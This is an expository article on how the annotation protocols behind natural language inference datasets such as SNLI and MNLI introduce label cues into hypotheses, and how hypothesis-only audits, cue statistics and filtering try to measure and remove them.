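# How annotation protocols affect the difficulty and artifacts of natural language inference datasets

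## How hypotheses are written for natural language inference datasets

Natural language inference (NLI), formerly called recognising textual entailment (RTE), is the task of deciding whether one short text, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. Researchers use NLI datasets to test how well language models handle meaning, and to train models that they then adapt to other language tasks. Both uses need many examples, but ordinary writing rarely supplies them, since a sentence seldom appears next to one that contradicts it. Since 2015, the makers of most large NLI datasets have therefore paid people to write the hypotheses. How they set up that job affects how hard the examples are and how much the hypothesis alone reveals about the right answer.

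### The task and its three labels

Each example pairs a premise with a hypothesis and has one of three labels. For the premise "A woman is carrying two suitcases up the steps of a railway station," the hypothesis "A woman has luggage with her" is an entailment, because it must be true if the premise is. "The woman is late for her train" is neutral, because it could be true or false given the premise. "The woman is asleep on a bench" is a contradiction, because it must be false if the premise is true.

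Hypotheses are judged by what an ordinary reader would infer from the premise. In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) ask whether a reasonable person would infer that the hypothesis must be true, that it must be false, or that there is too little information to tell. Linguists usually define entailment more strictly, requiring the hypothesis to hold in every possible situation in which the premise holds. Under that definition, a logician could object that the woman's suitcases might be stage props. The looser standard, which *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls "entailment by democracy", is reasonable if the aim is to study inference in everyday language.

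Datasets differ in how certain an inference must be to count as entailment. Poliak (2020) recounts in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* that the organisers of the first RTE challenge, a shared competition launched in 2005, told annotators to accept inferences that were very probable but not completely certain. Lai, Bisk and Hockenmaier (2017), in *Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises*, deliberately kept that looser wording for their dataset. For the two best-known datasets, annotators had to write entailed hypotheses that were "definitely" true or correct.

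### What came before

Early datasets were small, and experts did most of the work. For FraCaS (mid-1990s), linguists wrote about 350 examples by hand, sorted by topics such as quantifiers, plurals and comparatives. The RTE organisers took sentence pairs from applications such as question answering and had experts label them. Partly automatic changes to photo and video captions gave SICK (2014) about 10,000 pairs. These changes also produced some odd sentences and, as Lai and colleagues note, spread negation unevenly across the labels, which made it easy to exploit. So NLI data contained clues to the label before researchers began paying people to write hypotheses freely.

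### The SNLI and MNLI writing task

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) presented the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), whose method later datasets copied. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, saw the caption of a photo but not the photo. For each caption, a worker wrote one new caption that was definitely a true description of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. The instructions gave an example of each, all based on a caption about two dogs running through a field. The original caption became the premise and each new caption became a hypothesis, labeled by which of the three kinds the worker had been asked to write. Researchers call this method, in which a person writes a hypothesis for a given premise and label, elicitation.

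The photo solved a problem in earlier datasets by letting writers assume that both captions described the same scene. Without a shared scene, it can be unclear whether two sentences are about the same event. Bowman and colleagues give the example of one sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. These contradict each other if they describe the same sinking, and are neutral if they describe two. If annotators always assume one event, even unrelated sentences contradict each other, such as one about a judge's appointment and one about somebody's lunch. If they never assume it, contradictions almost vanish from the data.

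About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs in this way, split almost evenly between the labels. The hypotheses were short, mostly around seven words.

The team then checked about a tenth of the pairs. Four other workers, called labellers here, each chose a label for every one of these pairs. Together with the label from the writer, the worker who composed the hypothesis, each checked pair had five votes. Any label with at least three votes became the gold label, the one that counts as correct. All five votes agreed on 58.3% of the checked pairs, and 98% had a majority. The remaining 2% stayed in the release without a gold label, and researchers normally leave them out. The gold label differed from the writer's label in 6.8% of the checked pairs.

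The check covered every test and development pair but only a small part of the training data, so most training labels reflect only the writer's judgment. If the unchecked pairs resemble the checked ones, a five-person vote would overturn or fail to confirm about one training label in eleven. Agreement also varied by label. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral.

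Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, kept SNLI's three boxes but changed the premises. Their Multi-Genre corpus (MNLI), formally published in 2018, draws on ten kinds of American English, including fiction, government reports, telephone calls, travel guides and the 9/11 Commission's report. They replaced the word "photo" in SNLI's prompts with "situation or event" and wrote five versions of the prompt to suit the different sources. In total, 387 workers wrote about 433,000 pairs. Four labellers again checked each test and development pair, and earned a $1 bonus whenever they matched the researchers' label on a small hidden sample. The writer and all four labellers agreed on 58.2% of pairs, and 1.8% had no majority label. Williams and colleagues were surprised that agreement held up even though the premises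 no longer described a photo.

### What a dataset maker can change

A protocol is the procedure for making a dataset, from choosing the source texts to the final check. SNLI's creators made many choices in designing their protocol, and later teams kept most of them. Hu, Richardson and colleagues (2020) followed the MNLI procedure closely when they made *OCNLI*, a Chinese dataset, but deliberately changed several of those choices. Bowman and colleagues (2020) compared five protocols, including a baseline that copied MNLI's.

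| | SNLI | MNLI | OCNLI | 2020 baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premises | photo captions | ten genres of English | five genres of Chinese | Wikipedia sentences |
| Writers | about 2,500 online workers | 387 online workers | 145 language students | about ten professional annotators |
| Hypotheses per label | one | one | one or three | one |
| Pairs | 570,152 | 432,702 | 56,486 | 8,500 for training |
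| Share checked by labellers | 10% | 9% | 16–19% | none of the training data |

The premise limits what an annotator can write about. SNLI's premises are image captions, which describe visible scenes, so belief, obligation and the order of events rarely come up. Williams and colleagues found words such as "should" or "must" in 28% of MNLI development pairs and in fewer than 1% of SNLI's. Dataset builders can also use a full paragraph as the premise instead of one sentence.

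Some protocols have annotators edit existing text instead of writing a hypothesis from scratch. In two of the 2020 protocols, the text box already contained a copy of the premise or a similar sentence from elsewhere. For *WANLI* (2022), annotators revised both an existing premise and an existing hypothesis.

Some protocols also give writers rules and feedback. SNLI's FAQ page banned tricks such as reusing one sentence for many captions. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues report in their slides, *A large annotated corpus of entailments and contradictions*, that they updated the page about ten times to discourage overly regular data. Hu and colleagues told writers that a hypothesis could overlap with its premise by at most 70%. They paid about four US cents per pair, with a bonus for varied writing in one part of the dataset and a pay cut for breaking a rule in another.

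Dataset makers can also get hypotheses without asking people to write them. Lai and colleagues used a program to simplify existing captions into hypotheses, and paid people only to label the pairs. In *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020) compared two ways of pairing sentences automatically with the usual method of having people write hypotheses, and concluded that writing was still the best option known.

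### Why writers settle on quick recipes

Writers must produce three sentences for each premise and are paid the same for every acceptable one, so they earn more per hour by using recipes that work on any caption than by thinking hard about what each caption implies. For the woman at the station, the recipes might give "A person is carrying something", "A woman is carrying suitcases because she is going on holiday" and "Nobody is at the station". All three are correct and take almost no thought to write.

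*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reports signs of such recipes in SNLI. Entailed hypotheses often replace a specific word with a general one ("animal" for "dog") or drop a detail. Neutral ones often add a motive or purpose. Contradictions often use "nobody" or "no", or describe someone as asleep, since sleeping rules out nearly any activity. A cue is a word associated with one label, and an annotation artifact is a cue that comes from how people collected the data and that the task itself does not require. Using only cues, a simple classifier that never saw a premise labelled 67% of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label.

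The usual check does not prevent these artifacts because labellers judge one pair at a time. "Nobody is at the station" is a clear contradiction on its own, and the pattern shows only across thousands of pairs. Gururangan and colleagues likewise say that artifacts do not make any particular example wrong and that the problem is the overall mix of examples.

It is less certain how much of this is due to pay. Gururangan and colleagues offered speed as a possible explanation, but they inferred it from the finished sentences without watching anyone write. Hu and colleagues likewise say that people tend towards the simplest strategy, such as negating the premise. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) attributes the negation habit to mental ease, which would be a factor at any rate of pay. Bowman and colleagues used professional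 annotators in the 2020 comparison and still gave them regular feedback to discourage patterns such as always writing shorter entailments than contradictions. None of these studies varied pay by itself. Payment per item probably makes the habit worse, but it seems unlikely to be the whole cause.

### Three reasons for a low score

Researchers usually measure a dataset's difficulty by how badly a specific model does on it. If a team changes its protocol and the model's accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, the drop could have any of three causes.

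An NLI dataset may be harder because its inferences are more demanding. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) separates entailments that follow from the wording, by synonym or paraphrase, from implied ones that need a further step of logic, world knowledge or reading between the lines. It reports that most NLI benchmarks contain mostly the first kind. A protocol that elicits more implied entailments makes the data harder in the sense most people care about. Williams and colleagues claimed that MNLI was harder in this way. ESIM, a neural network close to the best of its day, scored 86.7% on SNLI and about 72% on MNLI when trained on each. Individual labellers matched the gold label 89.0% of the time on SNLI and 88.7% on MNLI, so bad labels are unlikely to explain the gap.

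A second possibility is that the model is losing points on items that are ambiguous or have noisy labels. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, list careless labels, guidelines that leave a case open, and legitimate disagreement as sources of such problems. For example, people can reasonably disagree about whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, read 40 MNLI items that Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from Meta, had got "wrong", and found that all were ambiguous to some degree. On one of them, 31 of 100 human annotators had chosen the model's answer.

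The neutral label causes much of this trouble. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) had five new annotators label each of 225 SNLI pairs whose gold label was neutral. All five agreed on 105 of them, and on 31 the majority chose entailment. The researchers had picked pairs whose labels tend to change when people see the photo the premise describes, so these rates will not hold for SNLI as a whole. Even on three-to-two splits, annotators rated their confidence at 4.7 out of 6 on average, which suggests they were not guessing.

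The third reason is that a model that has learned from SNLI that "nobody" means contradiction can't use that cue on data whose writers were not allowed to use the word, so its score can drop even if the new inferences are no harder for a reader. Gururangan and colleagues split SNLI's test set by whether a classifier that saw only the hypothesis labelled each item correctly. ESIM scored 92.6% on the items the classifier got right and 71.3% on those it got wrong. Label noise may explain some of that gap, because the cues in a mislabelled pair tend to point away from its official label, so the classifier is more likely to get such pairs wrong.

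Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these three, and further measurements help only in part. Human agreement on the same items gives some idea of how much noise there is, although the usual figure is inflated because each person's vote helped decide the gold label it is compared with. Hu and colleagues avoided this by giving 300 OCNLI test items to five new people, who scored 90.3% against 78.2% for the best model. Accuracy from the hypothesis alone shows how strong the cues are within a dataset, but not whether a model learned the same cues elsewhere. To find that out, a researcher has to examine the model's training data.

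## Audits of finished datasets: predicting the label from the hypothesis alone

The most direct way to measure the cues in a finished dataset is to test how well a hypothesis-only classifier predicts the labels. Researchers train this classifier on the hypotheses and labels of the training set, without the premises, then test it on unseen hypotheses from the same dataset. The hypothesis alone should not be enough to determine the label. Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, gives the example "Two children are swimming in the pool", which follows from a premise about two boys swimming, contradicts one about two women swimming, and is neutral if the premise is about two girls playing basketball. If the classifier still scores higher than always guessing the most common label, the training hypotheses must contain information about the labels. *Measuring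 and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) interprets the test the same way.

### The three audits of 2018

Three groups ran this test independently at about the same time. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf text classifier that ignores word order except within pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67.0% of hypotheses correctly on SNLI, 53.9% on the MNLI test set with the same genres as the training data, and 52.3% on the MNLI test set with different genres. Always choosing the most common label would have scored between 34% and 36% on each test set. Two other kinds of classifier gave similar results.

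Tsuchiya used Naive Bayes, which scores each label by how typical the hypothesis's words are of it. It reached 63.3% on SNLI against a baseline of 34.3%. On SICK, the earlier dataset made by applying rules to captions, it only matched the baseline of 56.7%, answering "neutral" for 4,919 of the 4,927 test pairs. SNLI and SICK describe similar everyday scenes in nearly the same vocabulary, so Tsuchiya suggested that the difference came from the method of composition, since people wrote SNLI's hypotheses freely and rules produced SICK's. That may well be right, but the comparison is weak. SICK had 4,500 training pairs against SNLI's 549,367, and more than half of SICK's were neutral, so a classifier with little to learn from would do best by always answering "neutral".

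*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak et al., 2018) audited ten datasets and grouped them by how they were built. In the two elicited datasets, people wrote the hypotheses. In five others, programs or rules produced the pairs and people judged them. In the three recast datasets, a program converted data from another language task into NLI pairs. The classifier was the hypothesis half of InferSent, a neural network that did well on SNLI at the time. The table below gives its accuracy on each test set, or on the development set for MNLI. The last column gives the share of the baseline's errors that the classifier removed, calculated from the two accuracies.

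| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Pairs | Commonest label | Hypothesis only | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | people wrote them | 550,000 | 34.3% | 69.0% | 53% |
| MNLI | people wrote them | 425,000 | 35.5% | 55.5% | 31% |
| SPR | a program filled templates (recast) | 150,000 | 65.4% | 86.6% | 61% |
| FN+ | a program swapped in paraphrases (recast) | 150,000 | 57.5% | 61.1% | 9% |
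| JOCI | a program generated them; people judged | 30,000 | 57.3% | 62.6% | 13% |
| SciTail | quiz answers became statements; people judged | 25,000 | 60.0% | 66.6% | 16% |
| SICK | rules changed captions; people judged | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% | 0% |
| MPE | a program simplified captions; people judged | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% | 0% |
| ADD-1 | adjectives went in or out; people judged | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% | 0% |
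| DPR | nouns replaced pronouns (recast) | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% |

The classifier beat the baseline on six of the ten datasets. The SciTail result is a little doubtful because the paper gives the same accuracy, 66.56%, for the development and test sets. SNLI and MNLI show the largest gains relative to the baseline, and SNLI also shows the largest gain in percentage points. Poliak and colleagues saw no clear trend by method of construction and were cautious about concluding that free writing puts cues into a dataset. There are two reasons to share their caution.

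One problem is that the comparison cannot separate the method of construction from the amount of training data, since every dataset with 25,000 pairs or more showed a gain and every dataset with 10,000 or fewer showed none. Size is probably not the whole explanation. When Bowman and colleagues trained a hypothesis-only classifier on 8,500 MNLI pairs for their 2020 comparison of protocols, it still reached 56.8%. But they started from RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on a great deal of text, while Poliak and colleagues used a network with far less pretraining.

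Hypothesis-only classifiers can score highly for different reasons. SPR asks about properties of the participants in an event, with hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient". A classifier can get both right by knowing something about experts and campaigns. Poliak and colleagues treat this as a separate category because the classifier uses a fact about the world, although it still doesn't infer anything from a premise. In FN+, the signal seems to be grammar. Swapping in a bad paraphrase produced sentences such as "That is the way the system creations", and those pairs are labelled "not entailed". Poliak and colleagues read 200 of the hypotheses. Of the 50 that the classifier had correctly called entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of the 50 that it had correctly called not entailed. SNLI was the only dataset where they traced the score mainly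 to particular words that writers favoured for particular labels.

### Measuring how strongly a word points to a label

To find those words, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

Here p(word, label) is the probability that the word and label occur together, and p(word) and p(label) are their separate probabilities. Dividing the top and bottom by p(word) gives the logarithm of p(label given word) / p(label), so PMI is 0 when the label is equally likely with or without the word. With three equally common labels, its maximum is log 3, about 1.10, reached when a word occurs with only one label.

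In Bowman and colleagues' sample of 8,500 MNLI pairs, the word "no" occurs 461 times, and 407 of these (88.3%) are in contradictions. If a third of all pairs are contradictions, the ratio of the two shares is 0.883 / 0.333 = 2.65, and its natural logarithm is 0.97. The published figure is 0.93.

The difference comes from smoothing, which means adding a constant to every count so that rare words do not dominate the list. For example, 43 of the 47 occurrences of "nothing" are in contradictions, a higher rate than for "no", so its unsmoothed PMI is also higher, at 1.01. But 47 occurrences are weak evidence and have little effect on a classifier's overall score. Smoothing lowers the PMI of "nothing" to 0.72. Bowman and colleagues cite Gururangan's method, which adds 100 to each count, but that would lower "no" to about 0.69. They probably added 10, which reproduces the published figures for all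 four of the sample's top words to within 0.005. PMI values from different papers are not comparable unless the smoothing and the sample size match.

PMI also doesn't measure how much of the dataset a word affects. A classifier that answered "contradiction" whenever it met "no" and otherwise guessed at random would be right on 407 of those 461 occurrences, compared with about 154 by guessing. Even if every occurrence were in a different hypothesis, that is a gain of 253 in 8,500, or three points of accuracy. The best single cue in the sample therefore explains only a small part of the roughly twenty-point gain that classifiers make on MNLI. Gururangan and colleagues likewise point out that the words most strongly associated with a label are not very frequent. In SNLI, none of the top five for contradiction appears in more than 3.2% of the contradictions. They take this as a sign that writers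 used many different shortcuts.

### The typical cues for each label

The words that best predict each label fit the recipes described in the previous section: general terms for entailment, added details for neutral, and negation or sleep for contradiction. SNLI's entailment list also includes scenery words such as "outdoors". Both "animals" and "outdoors" appear in the sample entailment in SNLI's instructions to writers. Writers also seem to have replaced exact numbers with vague ones such as "some" and "at least". Neutral hypotheses tend to include motives and descriptive words such as "tall", "sad" and "favorite". *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* also links neutral to word pairs about intentions or expected results, such as "waiting for", "practicing for" and "is winning".

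The photographs strongly influenced the contradiction cues in SNLI. Of the ten words that Poliak and colleagues list, three are about sleeping and four are used to say that nobody or nothing is there. "Cat" is also on the list, which Gururangan and colleagues attribute to the many photos of dogs, since a writer who needs a false caption for a dog can change the animal. In MNLI, which has no photographs, the cues mostly involve negation, with "no", "never", "nothing" and "any" at the top.

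In MPE, whose hypotheses are simplified captions of the same kind of photograph, most words are spread much more evenly across the labels than in SNLI. The few words that lean strongly towards one label are rare. For example, "smile" goes with neutral 83% of the time but occurs only six times. "Sitting", the most frequent word that signals contradiction in MPE, goes with that label only 51% of the time, compared with 88% for "sleeping" in SNLI. This comparison supports the idea that free writing produces strong word cues, and it does not depend on how well a classifier trained, but it covers only two datasets.

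Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, searched the training hypotheses for patterns of up to three words, allowing gaps between them, that predict the label. In SNLI, 96.4% of hypotheses containing "in this picture" are entailments, 99.7% of those containing "tall human" are neutral, and 94.2% of those with "in", any one word, and then "bed" are contradictions. In MNLI, the best patterns for contradiction are right more than 90% of the time, but the best for entailment is right only 71.7% of the time. A classifier that used only such patterns reached 64.4% accuracy on SNLI and 52.9% on MNLI, compared with 60.2% and 49.8% for one that used only single words, so multi-word patterns add only three or four points.

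Hypothesis length is also a cue. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words, while 60% of entailments have seven or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with at least twelve words are neutral, and a similar share of those with five or fewer are entailments. This fits the habits already described, since adding a motive lengthens a sentence and dropping a detail shortens it. Length is less useful in MNLI. In the 8,500-pair sample, the averages were 11.4 words for entailment, 12.5 for neutral and 11.0 for contradiction, and lengths varied by almost five words around each average.

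Gururangan and colleagues also found a pattern that a hypothesis-only classifier cannot use, because detecting it requires the premise. In 8.8% of SNLI's entailed pairs, every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, compared with 0.2% of pairs with the other two labels.

### Splitting the test set into easy and hard items

A hypothesis-only classifier also gives researchers a way to divide a test set. The previous section gave ESIM's scores on the two parts of SNLI's test set, which Gururangan and colleagues call "easy" (the items that fastText labelled correctly without the premise) and "hard" (the rest). The best of the three models they tested, the Densely Interactive Inference Network (DIIN), got 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set, which breaks down into 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. Since the classifier had labelled 67% of items correctly, the headline figure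 is a weighted average:

0.67 × 93.4 + 0.33 × 72.7 = 62.6 + 24.0 = 86.6

The result matches the reported score apart from rounding. On MNLI's matched test set the gap was wider, at 87.6% against 64.1%.

Tsuchiya made the same kind of split with the Naive Bayes classifier, which put 6,219 of SNLI's 9,824 test items in the easy group. Two neural models scored 87.8% and 90.1% on that group and 57.8% and 65.6% on the rest. Models from the next few years did better on both groups, but the gap remained. RoBERTa scored 91.7% on SNLI in Liu and colleagues' tests and 82.7% on Gururangan's hard items. Those figures imply about 96% on the easy items, so the gap had shrunk from roughly 21 points to roughly 13.

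Gururangan and colleagues write that the bulk of the models' success comes from the easy items. That is true but not very informative, because two-thirds of the items are easy and any model would get most of its correct answers there. The gap in accuracy between the easy and hard items matters more, but it is hard to interpret. Mislabelled pairs tend to land in the hard group, as the previous section noted, and the way the split works causes two further problems.

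First, some of the easy items contain no cue, because a classifier that guesses among three labels is right a third of the time. If we assume for simplicity that the classifier either recognises a cue or guesses at random, then to reach 67% it would need to recognise cues in about half of the items and guess a third of the rest correctly. About a quarter of the "easy" group would then be lucky guesses, which makes the measured gap smaller than the true one.

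Second, the hard items still contain cues, some of which point to the wrong answer. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the premise describes a bare-chested man and the hypothesis a gentleman "with no chest hair". The pair is an entailment, but "no" usually goes with contradiction. A model that had learned that association would do worse here than on an item with no cue, so accuracy on the hard group can understate what a model would score on clean data. Liu and colleagues built a stricter split to expose this effect. They counted an item as easy only if every listed pattern in it agreed with its label, and as hard only if every one disagreed. These criteria excluded nearly four-fifths of SNLI's test set. RoBERTa scored 98.9% on the easy items and 75.8% on the hard ones.

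None of this proves that a particular model relies on the cues, since the easy items might also be easier for a model that reads both sentences properly. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) concluded in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* that a RoBERTa model trained on full SNLI pairs does use the premise.

### Why deleting the easy items does not clean a dataset

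Gururangan and colleagues warned against deleting the easy items that a classifier can pick out. In the 8,500-pair sample, deleting every contradiction that contains "no" would remove 407 of the word's 461 occurrences and leave 54, all in entailments and neutral pairs. "No" would then rule out contradiction completely, making it a more reliable cue than before. Deletion also removes good examples, such as those that teach a model that "animal" follows from "dog". Gururangan and colleagues suggested balancing the cues across the labels instead.

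Liu and colleagues removed the SNLI training pairs whose hypotheses contained patterns strongly associated with one label. They counted a pattern if at least 70% of its occurrences had the same label, which left 43.8% of the training data. Trained on this remainder, InferSent improved from 58.9% to 61.5% on their hard test items but fell from 84.5% to 80.9% overall. A random sample of the same size gave 56.0% and 82.8%. Compared with training on the full set, filtering gave a modest gain on the hard, misleading items and a larger loss on the rest.

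A new cue can appear after filtering, as happened in *SEA-NLI* (Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues, 2026). This dataset tests whether models understand Southeast Asian culture, using pairs that GPT-5.2 wrote and native speakers checked. The researchers discarded any pair that either a simple word-counting classifier or DeBERTa-v3, a strong NLI model, labelled correctly. GPT-5.2 then rewrote the discarded pairs and the filters ran again, for four rounds in all. Pairs that passed the first time became the "normal" set of 1,443, and rewrites that passed became the "hard" set of 717.

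Chomphooyod and colleagues then scored some simple shortcuts by weighted F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and averages over the labels. A rule based on how many words the two sentences share scored 57.0% before filtering and 39.7% on the hard set, so that cue weakened. A rule based only on hypothesis length, which labeled the longest hypotheses entailment and the shortest neutral, scored 51.0% before filtering, 39.0% on the normal set and 54.0% on the hard set. They attribute the higher score on the hard set to its surplus of entailments. That seems plausible, but the surplus itself results from the filtering and rewriting.

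### What a low score means

A dataset can contain artifacts even if a hypothesis-only classifier does poorly on it. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built two artificial datasets to show this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. For the first, they made three copies of each SNLI pair, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with the name of that label. Every hypothesis occurs once with each label, so no classifier can beat chance using the hypothesis alone, but a model that also sees the premise can read off the answer.

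A classifier that sees only the premises would catch that trick, so the second dataset hides the label in both sentences. Feng and colleagues added one code word to the premise (A, C or E) and one to the hypothesis (B, D or F). The label depends on the combination:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C in premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
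| E in premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word occurs once with each label, so neither sentence reveals anything by itself, while the two together reveal everything.

They then looked for something similar in the real SNLI. BERT, a pretrained language model, scored 88.3% with both sentences and 70.1% with the hypothesis only. Adding the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised accuracy to 74.6%, a gain of 4.5 points, or 15% of the 29.9 points that the hypothesis-only version had missed. In one example, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added noun is "camera". The model correctly answered "contradiction", and the most similar training items were about children smiling at a camera. The word "camera" does not contradict a sentence about a crying boy, even if the guess is reasonable because people tend to smile for photographs. A classifier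 restricted to hypotheses could not have revealed this pattern.

Even for cues that are entirely within the hypothesis, a score is only a minimum. It depends on how good the classifier is at finding them. On SNLI, the figures run from Naive Bayes at 63.3% through fastText at 67.0% and InferSent at 69.0% to BERT at 70.1%. On MNLI, fastText got 53.9%, and RoBERTa got 62.0% with the full training set. The amount and source of training data matter even more, as ANLI shows. ANLI (Adversarial NLI) is a dataset whose writers tried to produce hypotheses that a strong model would get wrong. Three hypothesis-only results for it are:

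- 34.3%, or about chance, for a RoBERTa classifier that Bowman and colleagues trained on 8,500 pairs sampled from ANLI's combined training set. This set also contains all of SNLI and MNLI, so only about one pair in seven was written for ANLI.
- 42.0% to 43.1%, depending on the part of ANLI, for a simple word-based classifier that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, trained on ANLI's own hypotheses.
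- 53.2% for the same RoBERTa classifier when trained on all 1.1 million pairs of the combined set.

The first result alone would suggest that ANLI has no hypothesis cues, and the third alone would suggest that it is close to MNLI.

### Audits of datasets with no training set

Many recent NLI datasets are only for testing models and have no training data. Some of their makers have adapted the hypothesis-only test to check for artifacts, which changes what the test can find.

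Shaik, Sadat and colleagues (2025), in *A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference*, collected 2,700 pairs of sentences from research papers in psychology, engineering and public health, labelled as entailment, reasoning, contrasting or neutral. For the first three labels, a program looked for neighbouring sentences in which the second began with a phrase such as "However" or "Therefore", took the label from that phrase, and deleted it. Three experts then labelled each pair, and the researchers kept the pairs where the experts' label matched the program's. To check for artifacts, they trained two models on only the second sentences of two older datasets of computer science papers and tested them on the second sentences of MISMATCHED. The models had average F1 scores of 54.6% and 56.5%, compared with about 78% when they had both sentences. Shaik and colleagues concluded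 from the drop that the dataset has no hypothesis-only artifacts.

The scores suggest that MISMATCHED does contain artifacts. Random guessing among four equally common labels would score about 25%, so the second sentence alone gives the models more than half of their improvement over chance. The drop when the first sentence is removed shows only that the first sentence helps too. In Bowman and colleagues' tests, removing the premise lowered RoBERTa's score on MNLI from 90.4% to 62.0%, a larger drop than either model's on MISMATCHED, yet MNLI has well-known artifacts. The high score from the second sentence probably reflects the way the datasets were built, since a program had labelled the older datasets using the same linking phrases. A sentence that originally began with "However" may still end in words like "has not been explored", as one of the paper's examples does. Models trained on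 computer science could not have learned cues found only in the new fields, so 55% is again a minimum for how well the second sentence alone predicts the label.

The check in SEA-NLI is further from the original test. Chomphooyod and colleagues gave two Gemma chat models the hypothesis without the premise and reported F1 scores between 21% and 29%. Because these scores are below the 33.3% expected from random guessing, they concluded that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts. They apparently only prompted the models, since they describe no training on SEA-NLI's hypotheses, the dataset has no training set, and they tested their other chat models with a prompt alone. If so, the models could not have learned which words go with which label in this dataset and could only have used associations they already had.

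A score below chance is also weak evidence that a dataset lacks artifacts. Without the premise, "neutral" is the sensible answer to almost every item. On three equally common labels, a model that always gave the same answer would have an accuracy of 33.3% but a weighted F1 of only 16.7%, so a model that answered "neutral" most of the time would be expected to score in the low twenties. Chomphooyod and colleagues do not report how the answers were distributed, so this explanation is a guess, but Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found a similar effect in other prompted models. When they removed the nouns from the input, one model gave the same answer to 96% of MNLI items. After they corrected for such constant preferences, six prompted models given only MNLI's hypotheses kept between 17% and 39% of their above-chance performance, so prompting can reveal some cues if researchers allow for the default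 answer. (Some of those models may have been exposed to MNLI during training.) On the English version of SEA-NLI's hard set, the length rule scored 54.0%, while the two Gemma models without the premise scored 23.3% and 24.5%. The prompted models therefore did not use a regularity that the researchers had measured in the same appendix.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used two language models to write 168 pairs in MNLI's style and 148 under instructions that ruled out the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. A classifier trained on MNLI's hypotheses labelled 65.5% of the first group correctly and 41.9% of the second. This is good evidence that the second group has fewer of MNLI's cues, but it doesn't rule out other cues. The instructions may have led the language models into habits that MNLI's writers never had, and a classifier trained on MNLI could not have learned to use them.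 Talman and Chatzikyriakidis do mention one difference, that the hypotheses in the second group are longer.

A classifier has to be trained on hypotheses from a protocol to find the cues that protocol created. If there is no separate training set, researchers can divide the test items into five parts, keeping hypotheses for the same premise in the same part. They then train on four parts and test on the fifth, repeating this until they have tested on every part. With about 2,000 items, a score well above chance would be strong evidence of cues, but a score near chance would mean very little, as the ANLI figures for small samples suggest.

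## Statistical theory of how writing habits become label cues

Audits find cues in finished datasets, but they don't establish how strongly a word must be associated with one label to count as an artifact, or why writers keep producing such words. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) address both questions with a statistical argument in *Competency Problems*. They combine an assumption about what a language task should look like with a simple model of how people write to derive predictions about larger datasets and editing.

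### The competency assumption

Gardner and colleagues assume that in a language-understanding task no single feature of the input should carry information about the label. In most of their analysis, a feature is the presence of a particular word. They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem, because a competent speaker can understand a word in almost any context and does not guess from the word alone. For NLI with three equally common labels, the condition is:

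p(label | word) = 1/3, for every word and every label

This assumption suits NLI well. "Nobody is at the station" follows from some premises and contradicts others, so "nobody" should not favour either label. The assumption is more contentious for sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text such as a film review is positive, because "amazing" does appear mostly in positive reviews. Gardner and colleagues accept that a system for sorting reviews can usefully rely on that pattern. They are concerned with tests of understanding, where a system could score well by spotting "amazing" without working out what the sentence means.

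### Writers as biased samplers

Suppose a task has two labels and meets the competency assumption. A writer draws a finished example at random. If it combines a certain word with the label that the writer does not associate with that word, the writer discards it with probability r and draws again. Half of all drafts containing the word have each label. Every draft with the expected label survives, but only a fraction 1 − r of the others do, so the expected label's share among the surviving examples is

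1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

With no bias, the share is 50%. It rises to 67% if the writer discards half of the unexpected drafts and to 100% if the writer discards all of them.

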